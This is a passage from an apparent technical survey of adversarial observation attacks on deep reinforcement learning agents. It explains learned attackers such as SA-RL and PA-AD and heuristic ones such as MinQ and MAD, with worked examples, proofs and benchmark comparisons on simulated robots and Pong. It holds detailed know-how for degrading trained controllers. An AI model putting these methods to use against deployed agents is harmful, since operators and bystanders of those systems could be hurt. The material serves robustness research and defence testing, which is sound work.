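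Suppose the victim's hip torque rises by 2 for each unit of tilt and by 0.5 for each unit of hip angle, and falls by 1 for each unit of knee speed. The false observation then lowers the torque from 0.60 to 0.46. The walker moves at 3.10 metres per second instead of 3.12 and receives a reward of 1 + 3.10 − 0.002 = 4.098, so the attacker's reward is −4.098. The attack has reduced the victim's reward by only about 0.02 on this step.

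The larger effect shows up in the attacker's value network, which PPO trains alongside the policy. Say this network puts the attacker's discounted future reward at −300 in the current state and −285 in the next one, where the robot leans a little further forward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the *advantage* of the proposed change, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, is

$$A = -4.098 + 0.99 \times (-285) - (-300) \approx 13.75.$$

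The advantage is positive, so PPO makes this proposal more likely in similar states. (In practice PPO usually combines such comparisons over several steps.) Almost all of the advantage comes from the estimate for the next state. That estimate, unlike Robust Sarsa's, is based on episodes in which the attacker kept interfering. But an untrained value network can't identify dangerous leans. The attacker has to cause some falls by chance before the network can learn which states come before them.

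The sign reversal also affects what the attacker gains from a fall. The attacker loses at least one point per step while a walker stays upright and moves forward, and a fall stops these losses by ending the episode. In HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, the attacker can only slow the robot or turn it around. If a victim's rewards have become negative, as they can in Ant, the attacker gains by keeping the episode going.

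### Why the attacker needs no gradient from the victim

SA-RL can do without the victim's gradients because of how policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO compute their updates. The probability of a whole practice episode, given its starting state, is a product over its steps:

$$\prod_t \nu_\phi(\Delta_t \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid \hat{s}_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms with $\nu_\phi$ contain the attacker's parameters. The victim's policy and the simulator therefore drop out when the algorithm differentiates with respect to $\phi$, which leaves

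$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[\text{attacker's return}] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\Delta_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The victim affects the update only through the sampled states and the advantages $A_t$, which the program gets by running the victim, so the victim could even be a set of hand-written rules with no gradient.

To cap each update, PPO compares the proposal's probability under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones, and maximizes

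$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\nu_\phi(\Delta \mid s)}{\nu_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(\Delta \mid s)}.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and the advantage of 13.75 from the example, the objective stops growing once the proposal is 20 percent more likely.

Without gradients from the victim's network, the attacker gets very little information from each step. One backward pass through that network would show how each of the 17 observed numbers affects a torque. SA-RL uses a single advantage for all 17 changes together, so it needs many steps to learn which of them helped.

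### "Optimal" in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues often put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name their trained attacker. The exact solution to the attacker's decision problem is the worst-case attack, but a neural network trained for a finite number of steps only approximates it.

Sun and colleagues formalized this distinction by defining an attack as having an *optimal formulation* if, for every environment, victim and budget, any exact solution of its objective is a worst possible attacker. SA-RL meets this definition. However, the definition covers only the objective, so a particular training run may still fail to produce a worst possible attacker. The network may be too small to represent the worst attack, or the attacker may never try the changes that would lead to it.

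The gap between SA-RL and PA-AD can be large even in a small problem. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL against a DQN agent in Mountain Car, where each observation contains two numbers. The lowest possible return is −200, and SA-RL reduced the victim's return only to −128. PA-AD, their own learned attacker, reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the game's uninformative rewards, which make it hard for SA-RL to find good attacks by trial and error. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the two attackers ended up doing equal damage. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that both found the worst case, which is plausible in such a small task, but two attackers can also do equal damage without either being optimal.

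For larger tasks, nobody knows the true worst case, so there is no known value like −200 to compare with. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the most damaging one.

### PA-AD: learning where to push the action

The false observation affects the return only through the victim's action. If two false observations lead to the same action probabilities, they do the same damage, so an attacker that tells them apart is learning something useless. Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action should change. An *actor*, which does not learn, uses the victim's gradients to find an observation that brings about the change. (This actor has nothing to do with the "actor" in actor-critic algorithms, which is a policy network.)

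For a victim that samples its action from a list of probabilities, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number per action. These numbers add up to zero, because raising one probability means lowering others. The actor then looks for the observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in exactly that direction. It can ignore smaller moves because, as Sun and colleagues proved, some worst attack always pushes as far as the budget allows. If the victim's policy stays the same in all other states, moving its probabilities in one state along a straight line makes its value keep rising, keep falling or stay constant, so stopping partway never gives the attacker an advantage.

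Moving in exactly the right direction is a hard constraint to satisfy, so the actor maximizes a looser objective in practice:

$$\left\|\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right\| + \lambda \cos\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\ d\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the change points exactly along $d$. Suppose a victim has probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the director outputs $d$ = (−1, 0, 1), which shifts probability from the first action to the third. One permitted observation changes the probabilities to (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), and another changes them to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). With $\lambda = 1$, the first scores 0.212 + 1.000 = 1.212 and the second scores 0.255 + 0.971 = 1.226. The actor would choose the second because its change is larger, even though it doesn't point exactly along $d$. Sun and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 and found little difference in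 the damage.

Against a DQN agent, the director chooses a target action, and the actor searches for an observation that gives this action the largest margin over the next-best action. No relaxation is needed in this case.

For robots, the director outputs a target torque for each motor, and the actor minimizes the distance between the target and the victim's actual output:

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \left\|\pi(\hat{s}) - \hat{a}\right\|.$$

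In the walker example, the hip torque is 0.60 and the target is 0.40. The gradient shows that lower tilt, lower hip angle and higher knee speed all reduce the torque. One fast gradient step changes each by the full 0.05, which lowers the torque to 0.425. In the SA-RL example, the attacker raised the hip angle, which worked slightly against the other two changes. PA-AD gets all three signs from the gradient, so the director only has to learn that a weaker hip torque is harmful at this moment. The program then stores the state, the director's output, the negated reward and the next state, and updates the director just as SA-RL updates its attacker.

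A single fast gradient step always uses the whole budget, so it can overshoot the target. With a target of 0.50, the torque would still drop to 0.425. Several smaller gradient steps could stop closer to the target but would need more computation per time step. Sun and colleagues used the single step against ordinary victims and 30 steps of projected gradient descent against robustly trained Atari agents.

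The PA-AD paper is not entirely clear about which actor was used to attack the robots. The main text describes the target-torque version, which has no $\lambda$. But the appendix reports results on Ant and Walker2d for different values of $\lambda$, and the scores for $\lambda = 1$ are identical to those in the main comparison. The appendix also attributes PA-AD's fast start on Ant to the actor, which pushes the policy as far as possible, so that even with an untrained director the attack does about as much damage as MAD. An untrained SA-RL attacker only adds random noise. The $\lambda$ results and the explanation of the fast start both suggest that the robot attacks used the distance term. If so, some of PA-AD's strength on these tasks may come from its built-in heuristic.

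PA-AD's formulation is also optimal if the actor solves its problem exactly, but the looser objective and the single gradient step each remove that guarantee. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than the difficulty of training a large attacker, and cite PA-AD's better results. Those results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of a smaller learning problem, because PA-AD also has access to the victim's gradients.

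### What each attacker must learn and what it needs

SA-RL and PA-AD both take the full true state as input but differ in their outputs. Atari agents usually receive four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

| Victim | SA-RL's output | PA-AD's output |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 changes | 3 target torques |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 changes | 6 target torques |
| Ant | 111 changes | 8 target torques |
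| Atari, DQN | 28,224 changes | 1 choice among at most 18 actions |
| Atari, A2C | 28,224 changes | a direction with at most 18 numbers |

Outputting fewer numbers modestly reduces network size for the robots. With two hidden layers of 64 units, a policy network for attacking Ant has about 18,500 parameters if it outputs 111 numbers and about 11,800 if it outputs eight. The smaller output reduces trial and error more, because the director varies eight numbers instead of 111. In a task with more action dimensions than observed numbers, SA-RL would have the smaller output.

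Russo and Proutiere shrink the problem in a different way, by condensing each image into a few features and training an attacker on those. Their method requires someone who knows which features matter in the game, while PA-AD gets the equivalent information from the victim's network.

After training, neither attacker needs the victim's rewards. SA-RL computes each false observation with one pass through its own network, while PA-AD still needs a gradient through the victim's network at every attacked step. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access to the victim's network could train a substitute agent and show the real victim the observations computed for the substitute. They did not test this, and the optimality result would no longer apply. They consider PA-AD more useful to defenders than to attackers, because people who test their own agent already have its parameters.

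## Proofs and small examples: when attacking step by step misses the worst case

To check how close a heuristic comes to the worst attack, we have to compute that attack, which nobody can do for Walker2d but anyone can do by hand for a problem with two states. Sun and colleagues used problems of about this size to prove that MinBest, MinQ and MAD can all miss the worst case, even when the attacker optimizes each heuristic's objective perfectly.

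### A victim with two decisions

This example follows the structure of the proof for MinBest, but the numbers are invented. In state 1, action A leads to state 2 and gives no reward, while action B ends the episode with a reward of 5. In state 2, both actions end the episode, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 0. The victim picks A with probability 0.6 in both states, and later rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

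The proof leaves out the observations and defines the budget as how far the attacker can shift the victim's action probabilities. If the limit is 0.4 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, the attacker can set the probability of action A anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 in state 1 and from 0.3 to 0.9 in state 2.

Without an attack, state 2 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and state 1 is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. Since A is the better action in both states, a MinBest attacker makes it as unlikely as possible in both. This lowers the value of state 2 to 3 and the victim's expected return to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6.

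An attacker that plans ahead does the same in state 2 but raises the probability of A to 1.0 in state 1. The victim always enters state 2 and earns 3.0 on average. The table gives the expected return for each combination:

| Probability of A in state 1 | State 2 not attacked (A: 0.6) | State 2 attacked (A: 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 (not attacked) | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

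The best choice in state 1 depends on whether the attacker will also attack in state 2. If it won't, it should keep the victim out of state 2, but if it plans to attack there, keeping the victim out protects the victim from the second attack. The MinBest attacker would do more damage by leaving state 1 alone, because the victim would then get 3.8 instead of 4.6.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for A and B in state 2, $r_3$ the reward for B in state 1, $\beta$ the victim's probability of A in state 2, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the largest shifts in the two states. MinBest goes wrong in state 1 whenever

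$$(\beta - \delta_2)\, r_1 + (1 - \beta + \delta_2)\, r_2 \;<\; r_3 \;<\; \beta r_1 + (1 - \beta)\, r_2.$$

The certain reward must be worth more than state 2 with an attack and less than state 2 without one, which here means 3 < 5 < 6. (The left-hand inequality is condition 19 in the paper, where the first $r_2$ is a misprint for $r_1$.) The planner's advantage is $2\delta_1$ times the difference between $r_3$ and the left-hand side, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

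The planner gains by steering the victim into a state that is valuable but fragile. If an attack lowered the value of every later state by the same amount, the ranking of the actions would not change and planning would not help.

### MaxWorst, MinQ and MAD

Sun and colleagues distinguish two attacks that both go back to Pattanaik and colleagues. MaxWorst raises the probability of the action with the lowest value, while MinQ lowers the expected value of the victim's action. With only two actions, these attacks are identical, and both give 4.6 in the example. The paper's proof uses a slightly larger problem, in which B also leads to a state with two possible rewards, but it relies on the same reversal.

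An attacker could also define the worst action as the one that gives the lowest return if the victim behaves as badly as possible afterwards. In the example, this version of MaxWorst finds the worst attack, because the worst behaviour in state 2 earns nothing, which makes A look worse than B in state 1. But it can overestimate the later damage. If the attacker could shift the probability in state 2 by only 0.05, steering the victim into state 2 would still give a return of 5.5, which is more than the 5.1 from steering it away.

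The paper's counterexample to this version is a single decision among three actions, so it involves no planning. The actions have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the victim picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker can move 0.2 of probability to the action with zero reward. Taking it from the action with reward 10 lowers the expected return from 6.5 to 4.5, while taking it from the action with reward 5 lowers the return only to 5.5. MaxWorst's objective rates both attacks equally because it depends only on the probability of the worst action.

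MAD does worst in the two-state example. Its objective, the total variation distance, is the same whether the attacker raises or lowers the probability of A by a given amount. Four attacks therefore tie for the maximum, and the victim's returns under them range from 3.0 to 9.0. Sun and colleagues note that implementations can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. In this example, it breaks the tie in favour of raising the probability of A in both states. The victim then earns 9.0, compared with 5.6 without an attack.

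Sun and colleagues prove that in some problems, no solution of the MinBest objective is a worst attack. For the other three objectives, they prove only that some solutions are not worst attacks. This is enough to show that the objectives are not optimal formulations, because their definition requires every solution to be a worst attack. In the two-state example, MinQ's only solution gives 4.6, so no MinQ solution is a worst attack there either.

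None of these proofs shows how often heuristics fail or how much damage they miss. The MinBest proof takes a given victim and chooses rewards that make the attack fail, and the rewards in Hopper or Pong may not have that structure. The size of the gap also depends on how far the attacker can shift the probability in state 2. If the shift is limited to 0.1 or less, MinQ finds the worst attack. With a shift of 0.6, MinQ leaves the victim with 4.0, while the planner leaves it with 0.

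### MinQ as the first round of planning

MinQ misses the worst attack because it values each action as if the attack stopped after the current step. The derivation below explains this more precisely using *policy iteration*, a standard planning method. It applies a textbook theorem to the attacker's decision problem and does not come from the cited papers.

Policy iteration alternates between two operations. The attacker first computes $V_k(s)$, the victim's value in every state when the current attacker $\nu_k$ interferes at every step. It then picks a new false observation for each state, using those values for everything that happens later:

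$$\nu_{k+1}(s) = \arg\min_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\right].$$

Suppose $\nu_0$ always reports the true state. Then $V_0$ is the victim's ordinary value $V^\pi$, the inner sum is the ordinary action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and the attacker minimizes the expected action value. This is the MinQ objective, so one round of policy iteration from $\nu_0$ produces an attacker $\nu_1$ that is an exact MinQ attack.

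In the two-state example, two rounds are enough:

| Attacker | Probability of A in state 1 | Probability of A in state 2 | Value of state 2 | Value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_0$ (no attack) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 5.6 |
| $\nu_1$ (MinQ) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| $\nu_2$ | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.0 |

When choosing $\nu_1$, the attacker compares a value of 6 for entering state 2 with 5 for ending the episode. When choosing $\nu_2$, it compares 3 with 5 and reverses its choice. A third round would change nothing, so $\nu_2$ is a worst attack.

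According to the policy improvement theorem, a round never raises the victim's value in any state, and it lowers the value somewhere unless the attack is already the worst possible. An exact MinQ attack therefore can't help the victim, as MAD did above. The same theory limits the damage that remains undone:

$$\max_s\left[V_{k+1}(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \gamma\, \max_s\left[V_k(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right],$$

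where $\tilde{V}$ is the value under the worst attack. This is a weak guarantee for one round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it only ensures that MinQ closes 1 percent of the largest gap, although it may close much more.

Robust Sarsa approximates the first round, because it learns its action values from undisturbed episodes. An attacker could approximate a second round by recording the victim under that attack and retraining the value network on those episodes. SA-RL and PA-AD do something similar in many small steps, because their value networks learn from episodes disturbed by the current attacker.

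The theorem assumes exact values, which real attacks don't have. The critic attack approximates MinQ using PPO's state values. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a robustly trained Walker2d policy scored 4,487 without an attack and 4,875 under the critic attack. An exact MinQ attack could not have raised the victim's discounted value. Practical MinQ attacks are therefore probably weak partly because their value estimates are poor, which better planning would not fix.

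In small problems, an attacker has no reason to stop after one round. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker who knows a finite environment and the victim's policy can compute a worst attack in polynomial time, for example with policy iteration. The proof also covers attackers who change the true state, the action or the reward. It splits each time step into four stages, one for each kind of interference, and treats the interaction as a single decision problem. An attacker without this knowledge can learn the attack from a polynomial number of samples. Both bounds grow with the number of states, so neither result helps with Walker2d.

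### The same shortcut in defences

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on defences, also defines a "worst-possible" observation as one that makes a DQN agent take the action with the lowest value in the true state. In state 1 of the example, that observation makes the victim choose B, which gives a guaranteed reward of 5. An observation that made it choose A would lead to a lower return if the attack continued.

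*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a robustness score called *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* for agents that choose from a list of actions. At each step, a program computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output that hold for every permitted observation. It uses these bounds to find the actions an attacker might be able to trigger, makes the agent take the one the network rates lowest, and adds the reward to the total. This takes one pass through the episode, while trying every sequence of possible actions would take exponentially long.

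Oikarinen and colleagues describe the score as a good estimate of the return under the worst possible sequence of attacks, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose the victim in the two-state problem always takes A, and the attacker can trigger either action in either state. The greedy procedure picks B immediately and gives a score of 5, but the sequence A, B earns 0. The score can also be too pessimistic, because loose bounds may include actions that no permitted observation would trigger. If the greedy estimate is close to the truth in Atari games, reversals like the one in the example must be rare there or have little effect on the return. Such reversals also have fewer chances to occur when agents resist most changes of action.

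### A problem where planning hardly matters

Sun and colleagues also compared several attacks on a problem with two states and three actions, in which the victim keeps moving between the states and $\gamma$ is 0.8. The attacker can change the victim's action probabilities only in state 1, by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. In their plots, PA-AD found the lowest possible value, but MinBest, MaxWorst and MAD did not.

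The published rewards and transition probabilities are enough to calculate how much each attack missed. The values below come from such a calculation, which assumes that the paper lists its numbers state by state:

| Attack | Victim's value in state 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.561 |
| MAD, six tied solutions | 1.398 to 1.733 |
| MaxWorst | 1.411 |
| MinBest, lowering the highest-valued action | 1.398 |
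| Exact MinQ | 1.380 |
| Worst possible | 1.379 |

Exact MinQ, which does not appear in the plots, does about 99 percent of the possible damage. The attacker interferes in only one of the two states, and this does not change the ranking of the three actions there, so planning for later attacks makes almost no difference. MaxWorst and MinBest do less damage because each targets a single action and ignores how the other two compare.

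The result for MinBest also depends on whether "best" means the victim's most likely action or its most valuable one. MinBest relies on the two being the same, but this victim's most likely action, with a probability of 0.429, is not its most valuable. An attacker that lowers the probability of that action raises the victim's value to 1.594.

### A victim without a neural network

Most observation attacks exploit a network's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input. The grid example of Zhang and colleagues removes this weakness by storing the victim's policy in a table, but the worst-case attacker still repeatedly drives the victim into a trap.

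The victim's total undiscounted reward can fall without limit because hitting a trap, unlike reaching the target, does not end the game. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues used, the return can't fall below −10.

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to separate errors in a neural network from weaknesses in the policy. A smoother network would not help here, because the attacker reports a real cell and the victim takes the action that would be right in that cell. They compare the worst attack only with no attack, so the example does not show whether the attacker needed to plan. An exact MinQ attacker might also have driven the victim into the traps.

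The attack works so well partly because the victim acts on every observation as if it were correct. Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and used SARSOP, a planner for problems with incomplete information, to compute a new policy for the victim. The new policy has eight memory states, which let it use past observations as well as the current one, and it earned close to the full reward against the same attacker. That attacker was the worst case only for the original victim, so an attacker trained against the new policy might reduce its reward more.

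### CartPole and Mountain Car

Sun and colleagues compared SA-RL with PA-AD on two small control tasks where the worst case is nearly known. In CartPole, both attackers ended up doing equal damage, but PA-AD reached that level faster on average over ten training runs.

Mountain Car provides a firmer check because the victim loses one point per step until the car gets out of the valley, for at most 200 steps. The return under PA-AD was −199.45, so the car almost never got out. Under SA-RL it was −128, so the car still escaped after 128 steps on average.

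The reward is uninformative because the attacker gains one point for every step the car stays in the valley, whatever change the attacker made on that step. The attacker can only tell good changes from bad ones by how long the car takes to escape. PA-AD receives the same reward, but its director only has to choose among three actions (push left, push right or coast). Sun and colleagues also attribute PA-AD's advantage to its restriction to the largest changes the budget allows.

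No heuristic attack was reported for either task, so these checks compare only two learned attackers. SA-RL fell short in Mountain Car even though it had the right objective, so a heuristic with the wrong objective but good action values could have done more damage there.

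## Comparisons on undefended policies: simulated robots and video games

In 2018 and 2019, two teams used reinforcement learning to train attackers and compared them with gradient attacks on Pong and a few small control tasks. Larger comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games followed in 2021. All the victim policies were trained normally, with no defense against altered observations.

### Steering a Pong agent toward the centre

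Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, tried to make Pong agents pursue a different goal. Their attacker earned a point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, wherever the opponent's paddle was. The experiment therefore measures how well an attacker can control a victim over a long game, not how far it can lower the return.

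The attacker is a neural network $g_\theta$ that takes in the four stacked frames and outputs a change for every pixel. The victim, a DQN agent with action values $Q_\phi$, receives the altered frames. Tretschk and colleagues treated the two networks as a single DQN agent learning to collect centre points. They kept the victim's parameters $\phi$ fixed and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r^C + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s', a') - Q_\phi(s + g_\theta(s),\, a)\right)^2\right]$$

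over $\theta$, where $r^C$ is the centre reward and $Q'$ is an older copy of the combined network. The gradient of this loss passes through the victim's network on its way to $\theta$, so each practice step yields a separate correction for each of the 28,224 pixel values. Training therefore needs white-box access. Afterwards, a single pass through $g_\theta$ produces the change, and the attacker needs no more gradients.

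The gradient baseline also involved planning ahead. Tretschk and colleagues trained five ordinary DQN agents from scratch to collect centre points. At every step, one of these agents chose a move and a fast gradient step pushed the victim toward it. PA-AD later divided the work in much the same way. However, the 2018 agents had trained only by playing the game themselves, while PA-AD's director trains with the victim and can adapt when the gradient step fails to produce a chosen move.

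Three of the eight victims were published OpenAI agents trained for 200 million frames. The team trained the other five for 80 million frames each. Every victim played 40,000 frames from each of five random seeds. Without an attack, the victims collected about 100 centre points by accident. The learned attacker raised this to the level of agents trained to collect them. The baseline did about as well on the team's own five victims, where its gradient step produced the planned move 86 to 95 percent of the time. On the OpenAI victims, the step did so only 49 to 61 percent of the time, and the baseline collected clearly fewer points.

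Tretschk and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the total change, and they gave the learned attack ten times the baseline's limit. Spread evenly, the larger limit allowed a change of about 0.017 per pixel, or four grey levels, which is visible but would not bother a human player. They had chosen the baseline's limit in a grid search because it produced the planned move most often, so a larger single step would not have helped, though several smaller steps might have. Since both attacks planned over the whole game, the result mostly compares a trained network with one gradient step as a way of forcing moves. The network did better against three victims and about equally well against five.

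### Mountain Car, CartPole and a lunar lander

In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) trained attackers to minimize the return itself. Two of their tasks were Mountain Car and CartPole, on which Sun and colleagues later compared learned attackers only with each other. The others were LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, and a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions.

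Their attackers learned with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for agents whose outputs are lists of real numbers. DDPG trains one network, $Q_\theta(s, \hat{s})$, to estimate the attacker's future reward after it shows the victim $\hat{s}$ in state $s$. It then adjusts the attacker's own network $\nu_\phi$ in the direction that raises this estimate:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\hat{s}}\, Q_\theta(s, \hat{s})\big|_{\hat{s} = \nu_\phi(s)}\ \nabla_\phi\, \nu_\phi(s)\right].$$

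The first factor has one component per observed number, so DDPG, unlike PPO, gives the attacker a separate correction for each number. However, these corrections come from an estimate that the attacker has to learn by trial and error. The method needs no gradient from the victim.

Russo and Proutiere compared this attacker with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, the most effective gradient attack they had found. For each task, they trained one attacker against a single victim, then tested it on that victim and on others trained the same way. The table shows the average percentage loss of discounted return at a budget of 0.05. The victims in the first two rows were trained with DQN, and those in the last two with DDPG.

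| Task | Gradient, practice victim | Learned, practice victim | Gradient, all victims | Learned, all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 14.5 | 49.9 | 14.5 | 28.5 |
| CartPole | 6.3 | 16.5 | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1.0 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| LunarLander | −0.4 | 17.9 | −1.3 | 11.8 |

The learned attacker did about twice as much damage or more in every comparison. Russo and Proutiere concluded that their attacks transfer well to other victims, and the CartPole results support this. In Mountain Car, however, the loss fell from 49.9 to 28.5 percent once the average included the other victims. If that average weights the three victims equally, the two that the attacker had not trained on lost only about 18 percent. The gradient attack, which computes new gradients for each victim, caused a loss of 14.5 percent, so the learned attacker's lead almost disappeared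 on unfamiliar victims.

The gradient attack had almost no effect on the two continuous tasks. Russo and Proutiere attribute this to DDPG, which tends to produce policies whose actions change smoothly with the observation. They also mention that some of LunarLander's observation values were not normalized, so a change of 0.05 may have been tiny relative to them. Another possible cause is the error that Zhang and colleagues later found in the continuous version of the attack, if Russo and Proutiere implemented it as published.

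In a separate test on Mountain Car, the average return was −103 without an attack, −135 under the gradient attack and −163 under the learned one. Russo and Proutiere then used the victim's gradients to guide part of the attacker's exploration. At each step, with probability 0.35, they mixed the random noise with a push toward the victim's least likely action, and gave the push more weight where the victim had a strong preference. This lowered the average to −174, although the benefit depended heavily on the settings. In some episodes the car still escaped after about 85 steps.

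The same paper includes a small problem in which the attacks can be compared with the exact worst case. An agent on a 6 × 6 grid loses one point per step until it reaches one of two corners, and the attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent never arrives from 27 of the 34 other cells under the worst-case attack, from 26 under the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, and from only 10 under the attack of Huang and colleagues.

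Russo and Proutiere use the grid to illustrate why gradient attacks fall short. It does show this for MinBest, but the value-based attack differs from the worst case in only one cell. On the control tasks, the value-based attack did at most about half as much damage as the learned one. The grid has exact action values and so few cells that the attacker can check every permitted report. Poor value estimates and imperfect searches, rather than the failure to plan, may therefore explain much of the gap on the control tasks.

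### Moving one object by one pixel

Russo and Proutiere gave the attacker far fewer options in Pong. A filter extracted the heights of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball from the screen. The attacker picked one of these four numbers and shifted it by one pixel, for example by drawing a paddle slightly higher. With so few options, the attacker could learn with DQN. The score of the victim, also a DQN agent, fell from the maximum to about −20 within 500 episodes of the attacker's training.

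Russo and Proutiere included no gradient baseline because they considered the attacks of Huang and colleagues too different for a direct comparison. Those attacks alter every pixel of all four frames with 32-bit precision, while the one-pixel attack changes a few pixels of one frame and uses 8-bit values, so an image file could store the result.

The attacker also has to redraw the object it moves. In *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, the slides for a conference talk, Russo and Proutiere (2021) call feature extraction the best solution computationally but note that reconstructing an image from altered features is not trivial.

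### Four simulated robots

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with five other attacks on the four MuJoCo robots. They trained 21 PPO agents per robot, attacked each with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and kept the agent whose worst score under these attacks was the median of the 21. They then ran SA-RL on only this agent. This procedure prevented them from picking an agent that happened to be unusually weak against SA-RL, but it also meant that they tested SA-RL on only one agent per robot.

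Sun and colleagues later added PA-AD with the same budgets. Their other scores match the earlier paper's to the last digit, so they apparently carried them over and ran only their own attack. During the tests the victims applied their average torques, without PPO's usual random noise. Each score is an average over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Clean return | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
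| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attackers did more damage than both heuristics on every robot. MAD did far less damage than the learned attackers, and on Walker2d it did little more than random noise, which left a return of 3,007. The Snooping version, which computes MAD on an imitation of the victim, left returns of 2,786 on Walker2d and 1,637 on HalfCheetah, about the same as MAD with the victim's own gradients. Better gradients would probably not have made MAD stronger on these two robots, because the weakness was in its objective. On Hopper and Ant, Snooping did much less damage than MAD.

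Robust Sarsa came much closer to SA-RL. SA-RL led by 158 points on Hopper and 250 on Walker2d, or about 5 and 6 percent of the clean return. The Walker2d scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 654 under Robust Sarsa and 516 under SA-RL, so with 50 episodes each, the 250-point lead is only about twice its standard error. SA-RL's score is also the best from a much larger set of trained attackers than Robust Sarsa's, which could account for part of the lead.

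The choice of victim matters more than this difference. Robust Sarsa reduced the 2020 Walker2d agent's score to 914 points, lower than SA-RL reduced the 2021 agent's. MAD hardly affected the 2020 agent but cut the 2021 agent's return by 36 percent. A comparison on one victim per robot can't show that SA-RL would beat Robust Sarsa on most Walker2d agents.

The Hopper result is steadier. The standard deviation was 238 under Robust Sarsa and 9 under SA-RL, so SA-RL seems to have made the robot fail in nearly the same way each time. An unattacked hopper earns about 3.2 points per step. At that rate, 636 points would be about 200 steps before a fall, and the 160 points under PA-AD would be about 50.

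### From standing still to moving backwards

SA-RL's lead over Robust Sarsa was much larger on HalfCheetah and Ant, at 1,149 and 1,140 points. In Zhang and colleagues' image sequences, Robust Sarsa stops both robots, while SA-RL makes them move the wrong way. On Hopper and Walker2d, the episode ends when the robot falls, before such a difference could appear.

One explanation is that Robust Sarsa estimates values as if the attack will stop after the current step. Without further interference, a halted cheetah would soon run forward whatever torques it applied now, so the estimated values of those torques would differ mainly in how quickly it got going. To run backwards, it has to push off the wrong way for many steps, and the first push is worth little to the attacker unless the later ones follow. SA-RL's value network is trained on episodes in which they do follow, so it can assign a high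 value to the first push.

Another possible explanation is the training data. Robust Sarsa fits its value network to recordings of an undisturbed robot, which is running forward almost all the time. Once an attack has stopped the robot, the network has to estimate values for situations that are rare in its data. SA-RL trains in the situations its own attack creates. Retraining Robust Sarsa's network on undisturbed episodes that start from positions an attack produces would be one way to separate the explanations, because it would improve the data without changing the assumption that the attack stops.

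PA-AD's score of −2,580 on Ant is harder to interpret because it could come from thrashing, backward travel or both. An upright ant that thrashed on the spot at full power for a whole episode would score about −3,000. PA-AD's score is much lower than SA-RL's −872, but the robot didn't necessarily move backwards faster under PA-AD.

Sun and colleagues attribute PA-AD's large lead on Ant to the size of the observation. SA-RL did better than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, which has a far smaller observation. However, PA-AD also had a clear lead on Hopper, which has the smallest, so observation size can't be the only reason for PA-AD's strength. Its access to the victim's gradients may also help.

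### Thirteen Atari victims

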